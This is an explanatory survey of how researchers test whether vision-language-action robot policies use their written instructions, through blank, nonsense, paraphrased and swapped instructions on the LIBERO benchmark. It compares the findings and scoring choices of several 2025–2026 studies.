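# Blank, nonsense and swapped instruction tests of vision-language-action robot policies

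## What are blank, nonsense and swapped instruction tests, and what can they show?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns current camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands for a robot. Researchers usually judge these policies by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task named in the instruction. On LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLA policies, existing models score above 90%, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues reported in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025).

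A robot policy's success rate alone doesn't show whether the instruction mattered. If every training recording from one kitchen scene shows the robot moving the same bowl to the same plate, a network can learn the movement from the picture without using the words. Since 2025, several research groups have tested for this by changing the text and leaving the scene alone. In a blank instruction test, the policy receives an empty string. In a nonsense instruction test, it receives text with no task in it, such as "xxx" or random letters. In a swapped instruction test, it receives a valid command for a different object or task in the same scene. Many policies still carry out the task that was paired with the scene in training. How much this shows depends on how many tasks the scene allows and which outcomes the experimenters count, and both vary between studies.

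### How the instruction gets into the network

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source policy of the same name with 7 billion parameters. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A much smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then takes the image vectors and the words of the instruction in one sequence and predicts the next piece of a movement instead of the next word. Each robot action consists of seven numbers. The designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and assigned each bin to one of the 256 least used entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model predicts seven entries for each action.

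The network learns by imitation. Human operators steer a robot through a task many times while a computer records the images and the commands. Every recorded moment then serves as a training example: given these images and this instruction, predict the action that the operator took. Researchers call the method behavioural cloning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write its objective for K tasks in roughly this form:

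$$\min_\pi \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{D^k}\left[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};\,T^k),\,a_t\big)\right]$$

Here D^k is the set of demonstrations for task k, o up to time t is everything the robot has sensed so far, T^k is the task (which reaches the policy as an instruction), a_t is the operator's action, and L is a penalty that grows as the predicted action departs from the recorded one. The penalty is equally low whether the policy infers the correct action from the images or from the instruction, and no other term in the objective distinguishes the two cases.

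Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines delete the steps in which the robot stands still. Data prepared this way contain no example in which the right response is to do nothing. The baseline model that Jang and colleagues trained themselves also had no training examples with an empty instruction. The training data therefore provide no correct response to a blank instruction, and the robot's behaviour in a blank test is whatever the network extrapolates.

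OpenVLA predicts one action per call. Many newer policies predict a chunk of consecutive future actions, and the robot carries out the first part of it before the network receives new images. Among the policies that Jang and colleagues tested, chunks run from 16 steps for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 to 50 steps for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They executed eight steps from each chunk, while the public settings for the same models range from 1 to 32. The policy receives the instruction again at every call, so a blank test normally withholds it for the whole episode.

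Blank tests of two models may not be the same test, because some policies wrap the instruction in fixed wording and some software replaces an empty instruction with a default. According to *FreezeVLA* (2025), a study of attacks that make these policies freeze, OpenVLA's template puts the task between "What action should the robot take to" and a question mark, with a short label before and after the question. SpatialVLA, another open policy, uses the same question without the labels. If the instruction is empty, both models still receive an unfinished question that mentions a robot and an action. In LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, the GR00T N1.7 policy by default replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." A blank test run with that default therefore gives the policy a vague request. Jang and colleagues switched the default off for their main runs and ask other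 evaluators to state the exact string that the model receives.

### LIBERO and its success rule

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how a robot can learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. It simulates an arm with a gripper working among household objects. Each task has a range of starting states and a goal predicate, a test that returns 1 if the simulated world satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the predicate requires the drawer to be open and the bowl to be inside it. The simulation stops as soon as both conditions hold. The result does not depend on how the arm got there or on the text the policy received, so an experimenter can give the policy any text and still find out which goals were met.

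In the scene file for that drawer task, the starting states vary little. The bowl and the plate each begin within a square about 5 centimetres wide, the cabinet begins within a square about 2 centimetres wide, and their orientations are fixed. Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations for each task, and the benchmark supplies 50 fixed starting states per task for testing. In Zhou and colleagues' formal description, training and testing share the same instruction, visual surroundings, objects and goal, and differ only in the initial positions, by amounts too small to notice by eye. They argue that a policy can overfit to its training scenes and still score near the top.

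VLA researchers mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The suites differ in what the instruction adds to the picture, and a little probability makes the difference exact. Write v for the images, l for the instruction and a for the action. The actions that a policy would choose from the images alone, its vision-only prior, are a blend:

$$p(a\mid v)=\sum_l p(l\mid v)\,p(a\mid v,l)$$

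In the sum p(a|v) = Σ_l p(l|v) p(a|v,l), the weight p(l|v) is how often instruction l accompanied images like v in training. If the same instruction always accompanied such images, its weight is 1, the sum has a single term, and p(a|v) equals p(a|v,l), so the instruction adds no information beyond the images.

LIBERO-Goal is the opposite extreme. Its ten tasks start with the same objects in the same places. Four tasks move the bowl (to the stove, the plate, the top of the cabinet or the top drawer) and two move the wine bottle. The others are to put the cream cheese in the bowl, push the plate, open the middle drawer and turn on the stove. At the start, each instruction has a weight of one tenth and only the text distinguishes them, but once the gripper holds the wine bottle, only two tasks remain plausible. Jang and colleagues compared the action chunks that one GR00T checkpoint produced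 for the ten instructions from the same observation. At the first observation, 11.1% of the pairs differed by no more than random sampling would explain. By step 75, when the gripper had touched something in most episodes, the share was 94.6%.

In LIBERO-Object, every task is to pick up a particular item and put it in a basket. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout identifies the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies one by its location. But the ten tasks begin from ten different placements, so a policy that recognizes the placement doesn't need the instruction, which Xie and Alanwar call redundant by construction. LIBERO-Long collects ten multi-step tasks from a larger,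 mixed set of 100. Consistent with this account, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that three policies lost more of their success on LIBERO-Goal than on any other suite when they received no language.

In the original LIBERO paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same learner with four ways of identifying its task. In three of them, an older language network (BERT, CLIP or GPT-2) converted the instruction sentence into a vector. In the fourth, BERT converted a bare label such as "Task 5". On LIBERO-Long, the average success during learning was 0.48, 0.52 and 0.46 with the sentences and 0.50 with the labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the sentence vectors worked as bags of words that told the tasks apart. They tested only one suite, with one small network and one method of learning tasks in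 sequence, so the result is weak evidence about today's VLA policies. The learner also always received a sentence or a label, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform without either.

### The test conditions

Five kinds of test instruction name no task. A blank instruction is the empty string, subject to the template problem above. A neutral instruction asks for action in ordinary words without naming one, usually "do something". A nonsense instruction has no meaning. Zhou and colleagues used "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", while Xie and Alanwar replaced the letters of the original sentence at random. A random noun, such as "umbrella", separates the effect of naming a thing from the effect of asking for something. A random sentence is grammatical but unrelated to the scene. Jang and colleagues used sentences such as "the coffee is hot" and "see you later", which a robot's microphone might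 pick up from a nearby conversation.

A robot that acts only on request should respond the same way to all five, but running several of them helps separate causes. If a policy behaves differently under an empty string than under "xxx", the mere presence of text matters. If it behaves the same under "xxx" and "do something", ordinary words have no more effect than gibberish.

Swapped instructions need more care because the replacement must be possible in the scene. This is easy in LIBERO-Goal, where every scene supports nine other tasks. Jang and colleagues rotate through them by giving starting state j of task k the instruction of task (k + 1 + (j mod 9)) mod 10, which is never k. In LIBERO-Object, Xie and Alanwar found five valid swaps per scene, because each layout contains only some of the other tasks' targets. They found none in LIBERO-Spatial because all ten tasks have the same goal.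 Fang and colleagues got around this by writing 15 new tasks for the Spatial layouts, aimed at objects that had only been in the background during training.

These swaps require different amounts of skill. A Goal swap uses an instruction and a movement that the policy practised in the same layout. An Object swap pairs a familiar instruction with a layout it never appeared with in training. Some of the tasks that Fang and colleagues wrote involve objects that are absent from the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular set of tasks. A robot that fails on such an object may have interpreted the instruction correctly but not learned the movement needed to carry it out.

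Other studies use instructions that fall between a normal one and none. Xie and Alanwar degrade the sentence over six levels: the original, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters and the empty string. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, add negations ("Don't pick up X"), remarks about manner ("Move slowly"), a changed object name, and a prompt that switches partway through the episode. Jang and colleagues also give commands that no robot could carry out in the scene, such as "paint the cabinet red" or a request for a banana that is not there. A policy that holds still for "xxx" but moves when asked for the missing banana is responding to the form of a command without taking into account whether the scene permits it.

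### The scores

Standard LIBERO scoring counts success on the task for which the benchmark built the scene's starting state. With the original instruction, this is also the instructed task, so one success rate covers both. When the instruction is swapped, the two tasks differ. Fang and colleagues report both outcomes, "faithful" when the robot does the instructed task and "biased" when it does the task paired with the scene in training. Under a blank instruction there is no instructed task, and where tasks share a layout, as in LIBERO-Goal, the standard success rate only measures how often the robot happened to do the task whose starting file the experimenter loaded.

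Any-task completion measures whether the robot finished any task available in the scene, instructed or not. Measuring it requires checking every task's goal predicate after every step. Jang and colleagues do this, as do Xie and Alanwar, and both groups attribute the episode to the first task completed. The score counts only tasks on the benchmark's list, so a robot that smoothly carries the plate to the wine rack, which is not a listed task, gets no credit.

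Some tests score which object the arm goes for, so even a clumsy attempt can be scored. Jang and colleagues record the first object or fixture that the gripper fingers touch. Fang and colleagues report a "grounding rate", the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the named object at any point, whether or not the task succeeds. The two measures can give different results when the gripper touches more than one object. For one policy on one suite, Fang and colleagues report a rate of 70.9% for the named object and 37.1% for the object of the scene's own task. These add up to more than 100%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in some episodes. Both measures require contact, so neither counts an arm that heads for the bowl but stops short.

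Jang and colleagues also check whether the arm moves at all, by sorting every episode into one of four categories. An episode is a completion if any goal came true, an attempt if the gripper touched something without completing a task, non-contact motion if the arm travelled 5 centimetres or more and touched nothing, and a non-start otherwise. They chose 5 centimetres because an arm under a hold command drifts by a few millimetres over 300 steps, whereas reaching an object takes tens of centimetres. Without these categories, a robot that stays still and one that waves its arm over the stove would both score zero.

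### Four hypothetical policies

The table sets out what four idealized policies would do in a scene that had a single task in training.

| Policy | Scene's own instruction | Blank, neutral, nonsense, random noun or random sentence | Swapped instruction, sentence familiar from training | Swapped instruction, sentence new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | Completes the scene's own task | Holds still | Completes the instructed task | Completes the instructed task |
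| Driven by the scene | Completes the scene's own task | Completes the scene's own task | Completes the scene's own task | Completes the scene's own task |
| Has a default task | Completes the scene's own task | Completes the default task | Completes the instructed task | Completes the instructed task |
| Breaks down on unfamiliar text | Completes the scene's own task | Moves, completes nothing | Completes the instructed task | Moves, completes nothing |

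The first column is the ordinary benchmark, which does not distinguish the four policies. A blank test separates some of them. But in a scene with one trained task, the default task is very likely that task, so the scene-driven policy and the default-task policy behave identically until the instruction is swapped. The instruction follower and the policy that breaks down both score zero on a blank test, and only the movement score distinguishes holding still from flailing.

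High success under a blank instruction shows that the images, along with any wording the template left behind, were enough for the policy to perform the task. It does not show that the policy ignores valid instructions. Low success is even harder to interpret, because the policy may have needed the information in the instruction or may have received an input unlike anything in its training. Because the input may be unfamiliar, a blank test only approximates the vision-only prior p(a|v). Fang and colleagues, who need that prior for their own method, estimate it both by dropping the text from the ordinary policy and by training a separate network that never receives text. They consider the separate network the cleaner estimate.

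The choice of score matters most when tasks share a layout. In an invented example, ten tasks share one layout and each has 20 starting states, giving 200 episodes. Under a blank instruction, the policy always attempts the same default task, putting the bowl on the plate, and succeeds 90% of the time. In the 20 episodes that start from the bowl-on-plate file, it succeeds 18 times. In the other 180, it puts the bowl on the plate 162 times, and the standard score counts all 162 as failures.

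$$\text{standard success}=\frac{18}{200}=9\%\qquad \text{any-task completion}=\frac{18+162}{200}=90\%$$

In nine out of ten episodes, the robot competently did something it had not been asked to do, so a reader who saw only the 9% might wrongly conclude that the policy is helpless without language. Jang and colleagues found similar gaps in five of the six checkpoints they tested.

If the same policy follows swapped instructions, its success on the instructed task might also be 90%. If it ignores all text and keeps putting the bowl on the plate, the instruction will name that task in 20 of the 200 episodes under the rotation described above, so it will score 18 out of 200, or 9% again. The two versions of the policy look alike on a blank test, but their scores differ by 81 points on the swapped test. In a layout with only one trained task, the policy defaults to that task, so standard success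 under a blank instruction is 90% and any-task completion adds no information.

### Why every condition needs the same starting states

A swapped instruction test must keep the original scene when it changes the instruction, so that the two call for different actions. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a policy trained on LIBERO-Object will fetch the ketchup when asked, in a scene where it learned to fetch the salad dressing. If the experimenter also loads the ketchup task's starting state, the layout also indicates the ketchup, and the run is an ordinary benchmark episode.

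Blank and nonsense tests need matching for a different reason. Some starting positions are harder than others, and a small shift of the bowl may make a policy switch from one task to another. If the blank condition draws easier positions than the original condition, the comparison mixes the effects of the text and the scene. Many of these policies also generate actions from random noise, so two runs on identical inputs can differ. Jang and colleagues therefore run every condition from the same 200 starting states and use the same random numbers to place the furniture and sample the policy's actions, so that only the instruction text changes.

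Matching starting states also allows a sharper statistical test. Suppose a policy succeeds in 150 of 200 episodes with the original instruction and in 140 with a paraphrase. Those totals could arise because 12 starting states succeed only with the original and 2 only with the paraphrase, or because the counts are 60 and 50. Only paired runs can distinguish these cases. Jang and colleagues apply McNemar's exact test, which uses only the states where the outcomes differ and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 0.01 for 12 against 2 and about 0.4 for 60 against 50.

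Fixed starting states do not remove all the noise. Jang and colleagues found that, under an empty instruction, the same state gave the same outcome with two different noise seeds in only 47 to 65% of cases. For one GR00T checkpoint, the overall completion rate varied by 10.5 percentage points between seeds. States from the same task file also tend to behave alike, so 200 episodes from ten files provide less evidence than 200 independent ones. To account for this, the researchers widen their error bars by resampling whole files first, but they caution that ten files may be too few even for that. Chance can produce a five-point difference between blank and nonsense instructions on one suite with a single seed.

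## What did LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus find in 2025?

In October 2025, two groups published altered versions of LIBERO, and both reported that robot policies pay little attention to their instructions. Zhou and colleagues published *LIBERO-PRO*, and Fei, Wang and colleagues published *LIBERO-Plus*, which varies seven features of the benchmark, from the camera angle to the wording of the instruction. The *LIBERO-Plus* abstract, as revised in December 2025, states that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". To find out how the policies use what they see, both groups also moved objects, and Fei and colleagues blacked out cameras. The instruction tests support the groups' conclusion about instructions well for LIBERO-Object, but their own results for LIBERO-Goal suggest the opposite.

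### Meaningless text on one task

Zhou and colleagues tested meaningless text on one LIBERO-Object task, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". They gave the policy that instruction, then the paraphrase "grab the salad dressing and set it in the basket", and then "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm fetched the salad dressing every time, with the same sequence of movements. They concluded that the policy was relying on the images and on movements memorized in training, and that even its success with the paraphrase didn't come from understanding the instruction.

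LIBERO-PRO doesn't report a success rate for the meaningless text, the number of episodes, or which of its three models produced the runs. The result shows only that one policy could do one task without usable text. The abstract nevertheless describes this as a property of the models in general. A year later, Jang and colleagues also summarized LIBERO-PRO in general terms, as finding that policy outputs were nearly unchanged under corrupted instructions.

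The choice of task also weakens the demonstration. The layout in LIBERO-Object identifies the target, so the arm may have fetched the salad dressing only as a default task. A swapped instruction would distinguish falling back on a default task from ignoring all text, but the demonstration didn't include one.

### Paraphrases and changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO does give rates for two other instruction tests. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and π0.5 for 50 episodes on each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. They used four OpenVLA checkpoints, one for each suite, and a single checkpoint for each of the other two models. In the paraphrase condition, they reworded the instruction but kept the task the same. In the changed-task condition, they changed the target object or the action, supplied new objects to match, and gave the simulator a new goal to check. Every object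 and action in the new tasks had appeared somewhere in the training data.

The table shows success rates in percent, in the order original instruction / paraphrase / changed task. Each rate is the average of the ten task rates in the suite.

| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98 / 98 / 0 | 92 / 93 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 2 |
| Spatial | 98 / 97 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 0 | 98 / 97 / 1 |
| Object | 99 / 98 / 0 | 98 / 97 / 0 | 98 / 96 / 1 |
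| Long | 94 / 96 / 0 | 82 / 82 / 0 | 93 / 93 / 1 |

No model's success rate fell by more than about two points on any suite when the instructions were paraphrased. The paper gives π0 a 90% success rate on paraphrased Object instructions, which would be a drop of eight points, but the ten task rates listed above that figure average 97%. On the Long suite, π0's success rate was the same before and after paraphrasing in nine of the ten tasks.

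In the introduction to LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues write that the models cannot "correctly follow slightly rephrased task instructions", but in the results they report that success was stable under paraphrase. They call this stability illusory and attribute it to overfitting. The mismatch probably arises because they classify paraphrases and changed tasks together as instruction perturbations, although only the changed tasks brought success down to zero.

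That explanation doesn't work for LIBERO-Goal. Its ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy that ignored the text could not score 98% with the original instructions, let alone with reworded ones. OpenVLA must have used the paraphrase to identify the task. Zhou and colleagues extended a conclusion from a salad dressing task, where the scene alone shows what to do, to a suite where the policy needs the instruction.

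The zeros in the changed-task condition are hard to interpret because the condition changes the objects and the required outcome along with the instruction, and it counts only completion of the new goal. A robot that reaches for the right object and drops it scores the same as one that repeats the old task. The zeros on Goal also seem at odds with a later result. According to Jang and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar gave a descendant of OpenVLA the instruction for another of the ten Goal tasks, and it completed that task in 97% of episodes. The most likely explanation is that the redesigned tasks in LIBERO-PRO combine familiar objects and actions in ways the policies were never trained on. If so, the zeros measure a failure to recombine skills, which could happen even if a policy used every word of the instruction.

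Another example from Zhou and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. The model they tested put the bowl on the stove when asked, and turned on the stove when asked, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both in sequence. They take this as evidence that the model understands neither the goal nor the relation between the steps. But both single tasks belong to LIBERO-Goal, so the model told them apart by the text. The demonstrations for the first task end when the bowl reaches the stove, so the model saw no example of what to do next.

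### Ten models with rewritten instructions

Fei and colleagues used a large language model to rewrite LIBERO's instructions in three ways. The first adds irrelevant context, so "push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes "before turning on the burner, push the plate...". The second replaces the names of objects with descriptions, so the plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". The third changes how much reasoning the instruction requires, as in "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". These rewrites are more drastic than the synonym swap that Zhou and colleagues illustrate.

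LIBERO-Plus tested ten models with public checkpoints. Four descend from OpenVLA. The first, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs a chunk of continuous actions in one pass instead of predicting discrete actions one after another. Two others are variants of it, one without a wrist camera and one trained on all four LIBERO suites together. The fourth, RIPT-VLA, continues OpenVLA-OFT's training by trial and error in the simulator. The remaining models include π0; π0-FAST, a version of π0 with compressed action codes; and WorldVLA, which also learns to predict the next camera image.

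The table below gives success rates in percent and the loss in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers cover all four suites. The last two come from the final version of the benchmark, which has 390 rewritten instructions for Object and 410 for Goal. For that version, Fei and colleagues removed the test cases that all or most models solved, so its scores are somewhat low.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Loss | Rewritten, Object | Rewritten, Goal |
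|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 49.7 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 15.6 | 99.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 73.2 | 22.1 | 76.4 | 47.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 97.6 | 83.6 | 14.0 | 98.5 | 47.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 | 17.4 | 80.8 | 45.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 39.3 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 22.2 | 71.5 | 47.3 |
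| Nora | 87.9 | 67.0 | 20.9 | 76.4 | 56.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 23.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 |

Rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest loss among the seven kinds of change. Only new background textures lowered it less, while a new camera angle lowered it by about 62 points. From this ranking, Fei and colleagues concluded that the models are largely insensitive to language. That describes OpenVLA-OFT reasonably well, but OpenVLA lost about two thirds of its success and π0 lost about a third. Only the text had changed, so it must have affected what the robots did. In one illustrated failure, the rewritten instruction called the target a dark-coloured dish and the arm went for the cookies, whereas a policy that ignored the text would have gone for its usual target.

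The two studies also report different success rates for OpenVLA on the unmodified benchmark. LIBERO-PRO reports about 97% across the four suites, while LIBERO-Plus reports 76.5%. LIBERO-Plus gives OpenVLA-OFT nearly the same score that LIBERO-PRO gives OpenVLA, so Zhou and colleagues may have run the newer OpenVLA-OFT checkpoints under the older name, although they cite only the original model. The "OpenVLA" results in the two papers may therefore not be comparable.

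Seven of the ten models did worst on Goal when Fei and colleagues rewrote the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points overall, but it scored 99.0% on Object and only 53.2% on Goal. Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes, cameras and wording, of which up to 4,000 had rewritten instructions. This didn't remove the problem. Success on rewritten Goal instructions was 55.1%, up from 47.6% for the version trained on all four suites together. Object scores had almost no room to improve.

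### Why a small loss under paraphrase is ambiguous

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for why OpenVLA-OFT barely reacted to new wording. The model might generalize well across language, match a few keywords to a task, or make little use of the instruction and choose its task from the images. Any of these would lead to only a small drop in performance under paraphrase, so the paraphrase test cannot distinguish between them.

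Fei and colleagues ruled out keyword matching because replacing object names with descriptions made almost no difference. On suites where the scene identifies the task, this isn't evidence against keyword matching, because a policy can succeed there without recognizing any words. LIBERO-Goal is a fairer test, and rewriting the instructions there cut OpenVLA-OFT's success nearly in half. The Goal score pools the three kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't show which one caused the drop. Still, the drop is better explained by a policy that has learned to associate ten familiar sentences with ten movements, and does worse when the sentences are unfamiliar, than by fluent understanding of the instructions or complete indifference to them.

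A later study, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), turned the ambiguity into an inequality. The experimenters keep the scene, the starting state and the success check of one task, but give the policy the training instruction of a different task from the same suite. If the robot still completes the scene's own task, it didn't need the right instruction. Let C be the success rate with the correct instruction and W the success rate on that same original task with the wrong one. The share of success that depends on the instruction is then

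$$r=\frac{C-W}{C}$$

Now let P be the success rate with a paraphrase. As long as the paraphrase guides the policy no worse than an instruction for a different task does, P is at least W, and the cost of paraphrasing has a ceiling:

$$C-P\;\le\;C-W\;=\;rC$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, W was 96% and r was 2%, so C was about 98%. A paraphrase of that kind could lower success by at most about two points, however badly the policy understood English. Its 99.0% on rewritten Object instructions in LIBERO-Plus is therefore almost no evidence of how well it understands language. On LIBERO-Goal, r was 100% and a paraphrase could lower success all the way to zero, so the size of the drop would be real evidence of how well the policy coped with the new wording.

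### The blank instruction test and the dispute over LIBERO-Goal

Fei and colleagues followed up by replacing the instruction with an empty string on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT's performance on Object remained largely unchanged. They concluded that the nominal vision-language-action model was behaving as a vision-action model. The wrong-instruction result in *Paraphrase Consensus* confirms that the policy doesn't need the text on Object.

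Their account of the other suites is less reliable. They write that only the Long suite degraded significantly, and they attribute this to the greater need for guidance in long tasks. Xie and Alanwar look at the same bar chart and see a large loss on Goal. The prose around the chart quotes no rates, but a short calculation settles the question. Let q_k be the probability that the policy completes Goal task k without an instruction. The ten tasks share a starting scene and the standard score counts only the loaded one, so the average over all ten is

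$$\text{standard success}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} q_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{10}$$

provided that the robot completes at most one task per episode. A policy that scored above 90% with instructions should therefore fall to about 10% without them. It could do better only by completing several tasks in one run, or by recognizing the loaded file from centimetre-sized differences in where the objects stand.

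Measurements agree with the calculation. Jang and colleagues cite a success rate of 11.4% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with blank instructions. In the experiment with wrong instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the original Goal tasks fell to zero, which also shows that the small differences between starting files don't reveal the task. Fang and colleagues found that removing language caused the largest losses on Goal. Xie and Alanwar's reading is right, and the sentence in LIBERO-Plus is wrong about Goal.

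The correction changes what the blank test shows. In the version with the error, the model ignores language almost everywhere and uses it only on long tasks. In the corrected version, the same family of checkpoints manages without text on Object but depends on it completely on Goal, where only the text identifies the task. The large loss on Goal doesn't necessarily mean that the robot stopped completing tasks. The calculation doesn't show whether performance on Long also drops, because most Long tasks have their own scene.

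### Replacing the target

In their third experiment, Fei and colleagues tested swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object. They replaced the target object in the instruction with another item from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot fetched the new item. Success rates fell almost to zero, with an especially steep drop for OpenVLA-OFT.

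Fei and colleagues report that in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot fetched the object from the original task instead of the one in the new instruction. In two runs, the instruction changed from alphabet soup to butter, and the robot still picked up the alphabet soup. It fetched the butter when told to fetch tomato sauce in the butter scene, the chocolate pudding when told to fetch salad dressing in the pudding scene, and the cream cheese when told to fetch milk.

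They describe the new targets as out-of-distribution objects, meaning objects unlike those in the training data. But butter, tomato sauce, salad dressing and milk are all targets of other LIBERO-Object tasks, so only their pairing with these layouts was new. The low success rate alone doesn't show whether the policy failed to process the object's name or failed to make a reach it hadn't practised. The runs suggest the first, because a policy that could process "milk" but couldn't grasp it would at least have moved the arm towards the milk.

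Fei and colleagues measured how often the robot fetched the new item but didn't report how often it fetched the old one. *Paraphrase Consensus* reports a closely related result: OpenVLA-OFT still completed the scene's original task 96% of the time on the Object suite when the instruction used the wrong name. In that test, however, the wrong name didn't have to refer to something in the scene.

Unlike paraphrasing, the blank and replacement tests can distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that relies on the images. A policy that understood language well would follow the new name, and so would one that only matched keywords, since "tomato sauce" had appeared in training. On Object the policies did not follow the new name, which leaves the third of Fei and colleagues' explanations, that they choose their actions from the images.

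The conclusion that almost all the models ignore their instructions goes further than the evidence supports. The replacement test covers only LIBERO-Object, the suite where the mismatch between action and instruction was "most pronounced". In the rewriting test, which covers all four suites, every model performed worse. The evidence supports the conclusion only for checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO and tested on LIBERO-Object.

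Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. The subtitle, which in 2025 described the paper as an in-depth analysis of the models, now describes it as a progressive robustness benchmark.

### Newer models in LIBERO-MOR

Newer robustness suites don't necessarily repeat these tests. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies, including π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, on all 40 LIBERO tasks. Four of its 22 alterations concern language, but none removes the instruction, replaces it with pure nonsense or asks for a different task, so the suite doesn't show how the newer policies respond to those changes.

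Chen and colleagues alter the language instructions in four ways. They replace words with synonyms, delete attributes and spatial relations to make the sentence vague, add one to three distracting clauses to the original sentence, or corrupt up to 24% of the characters. They test each alteration at three strengths, with 200 episodes per model at each strength. The table gives success rates in percent at the greatest strength for five of the seven models. For comparison, it includes the rate under mild JPEG compression of the camera images (quality setting 90), which people would hardly notice.

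| Model | Unaltered | Mild image compression | Synonyms | Vague instruction | Distracting clauses | Corrupted characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 40.5 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 24.5 |

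Nearly invisible compression lowered these models' success rates by 22 to 34 points, and other very mild alterations lowered them by similar amounts. Something besides the alteration itself probably lowered success in the altered runs, so comparing the language columns with the compression column is safer than comparing them with the unaltered rate.

On that comparison, synonyms made little difference to four of the five models. Vague instructions lowered the scores of GR00T N1.7 and TBD-VLA by more than 20 points, and those of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 by about 10. The models differed even more when characters were corrupted. TBD-VLA, which generates its actions in blocks by filling in masked entries, fell from 62.0% at the mildest corruption to 24.5% at the most severe, while OpenVLA-OFT fell from 66.5% to 58.0%. The goal and the scene are the same in these runs, so the models differ in how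 much the text affects them. A model that drops sharply when the text degrades may be using the words, or the unfamiliar text may be disrupting it. LIBERO-MOR has no swapped instruction test that could show which.

Most surprisingly, adding a single distracting clause to the instruction in LIBERO-MOR cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5% across all four suites and AVA-VLA's to 1.5%, while the other five models kept about 60 to 73% of their unaltered success. A policy that ignored its text input could not fail because the instruction got longer. OpenVLA-OFT's failures must also have included LIBERO-Object, where it fetches the right item even when the instruction names the wrong one. Yet it scored 99.0% on Object in LIBERO-Plus, where some of the rewritten instructions also contain irrelevant context. The contrast suggests a problem with how the longer text entered the model in LIBERO-MOR, and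 Chen and colleagues list instruction formatting among the things to examine.

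## Does a policy need the instruction when the scene already identifies the task?

Some policies do not need the instruction when the scene already identifies the task, but others fail about half the time without it. Xie and Alanwar measured this difference with a method from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. To find out which of two cues a person relies on, an experimenter makes the cues disagree and checks which one the person's answer matches. For a robot, the two cues to the task are the scene and the instruction.

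### Setting the instruction against the scene

Xie and Alanwar gave swapped instructions at each of their six levels of text, from the original sentence down to random letters and the empty string, and recorded the first task the robot completed. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5 on three suites, but did not test Long. On Goal, they ran 450 swapped episodes per level (10 scenes × 9 swaps × 5 starting states), enough to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points.

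The table shows how often the robot completed the swapped task on LIBERO-Goal, in percent.

| Text of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters or empty string | 10–13 | 7–12 |

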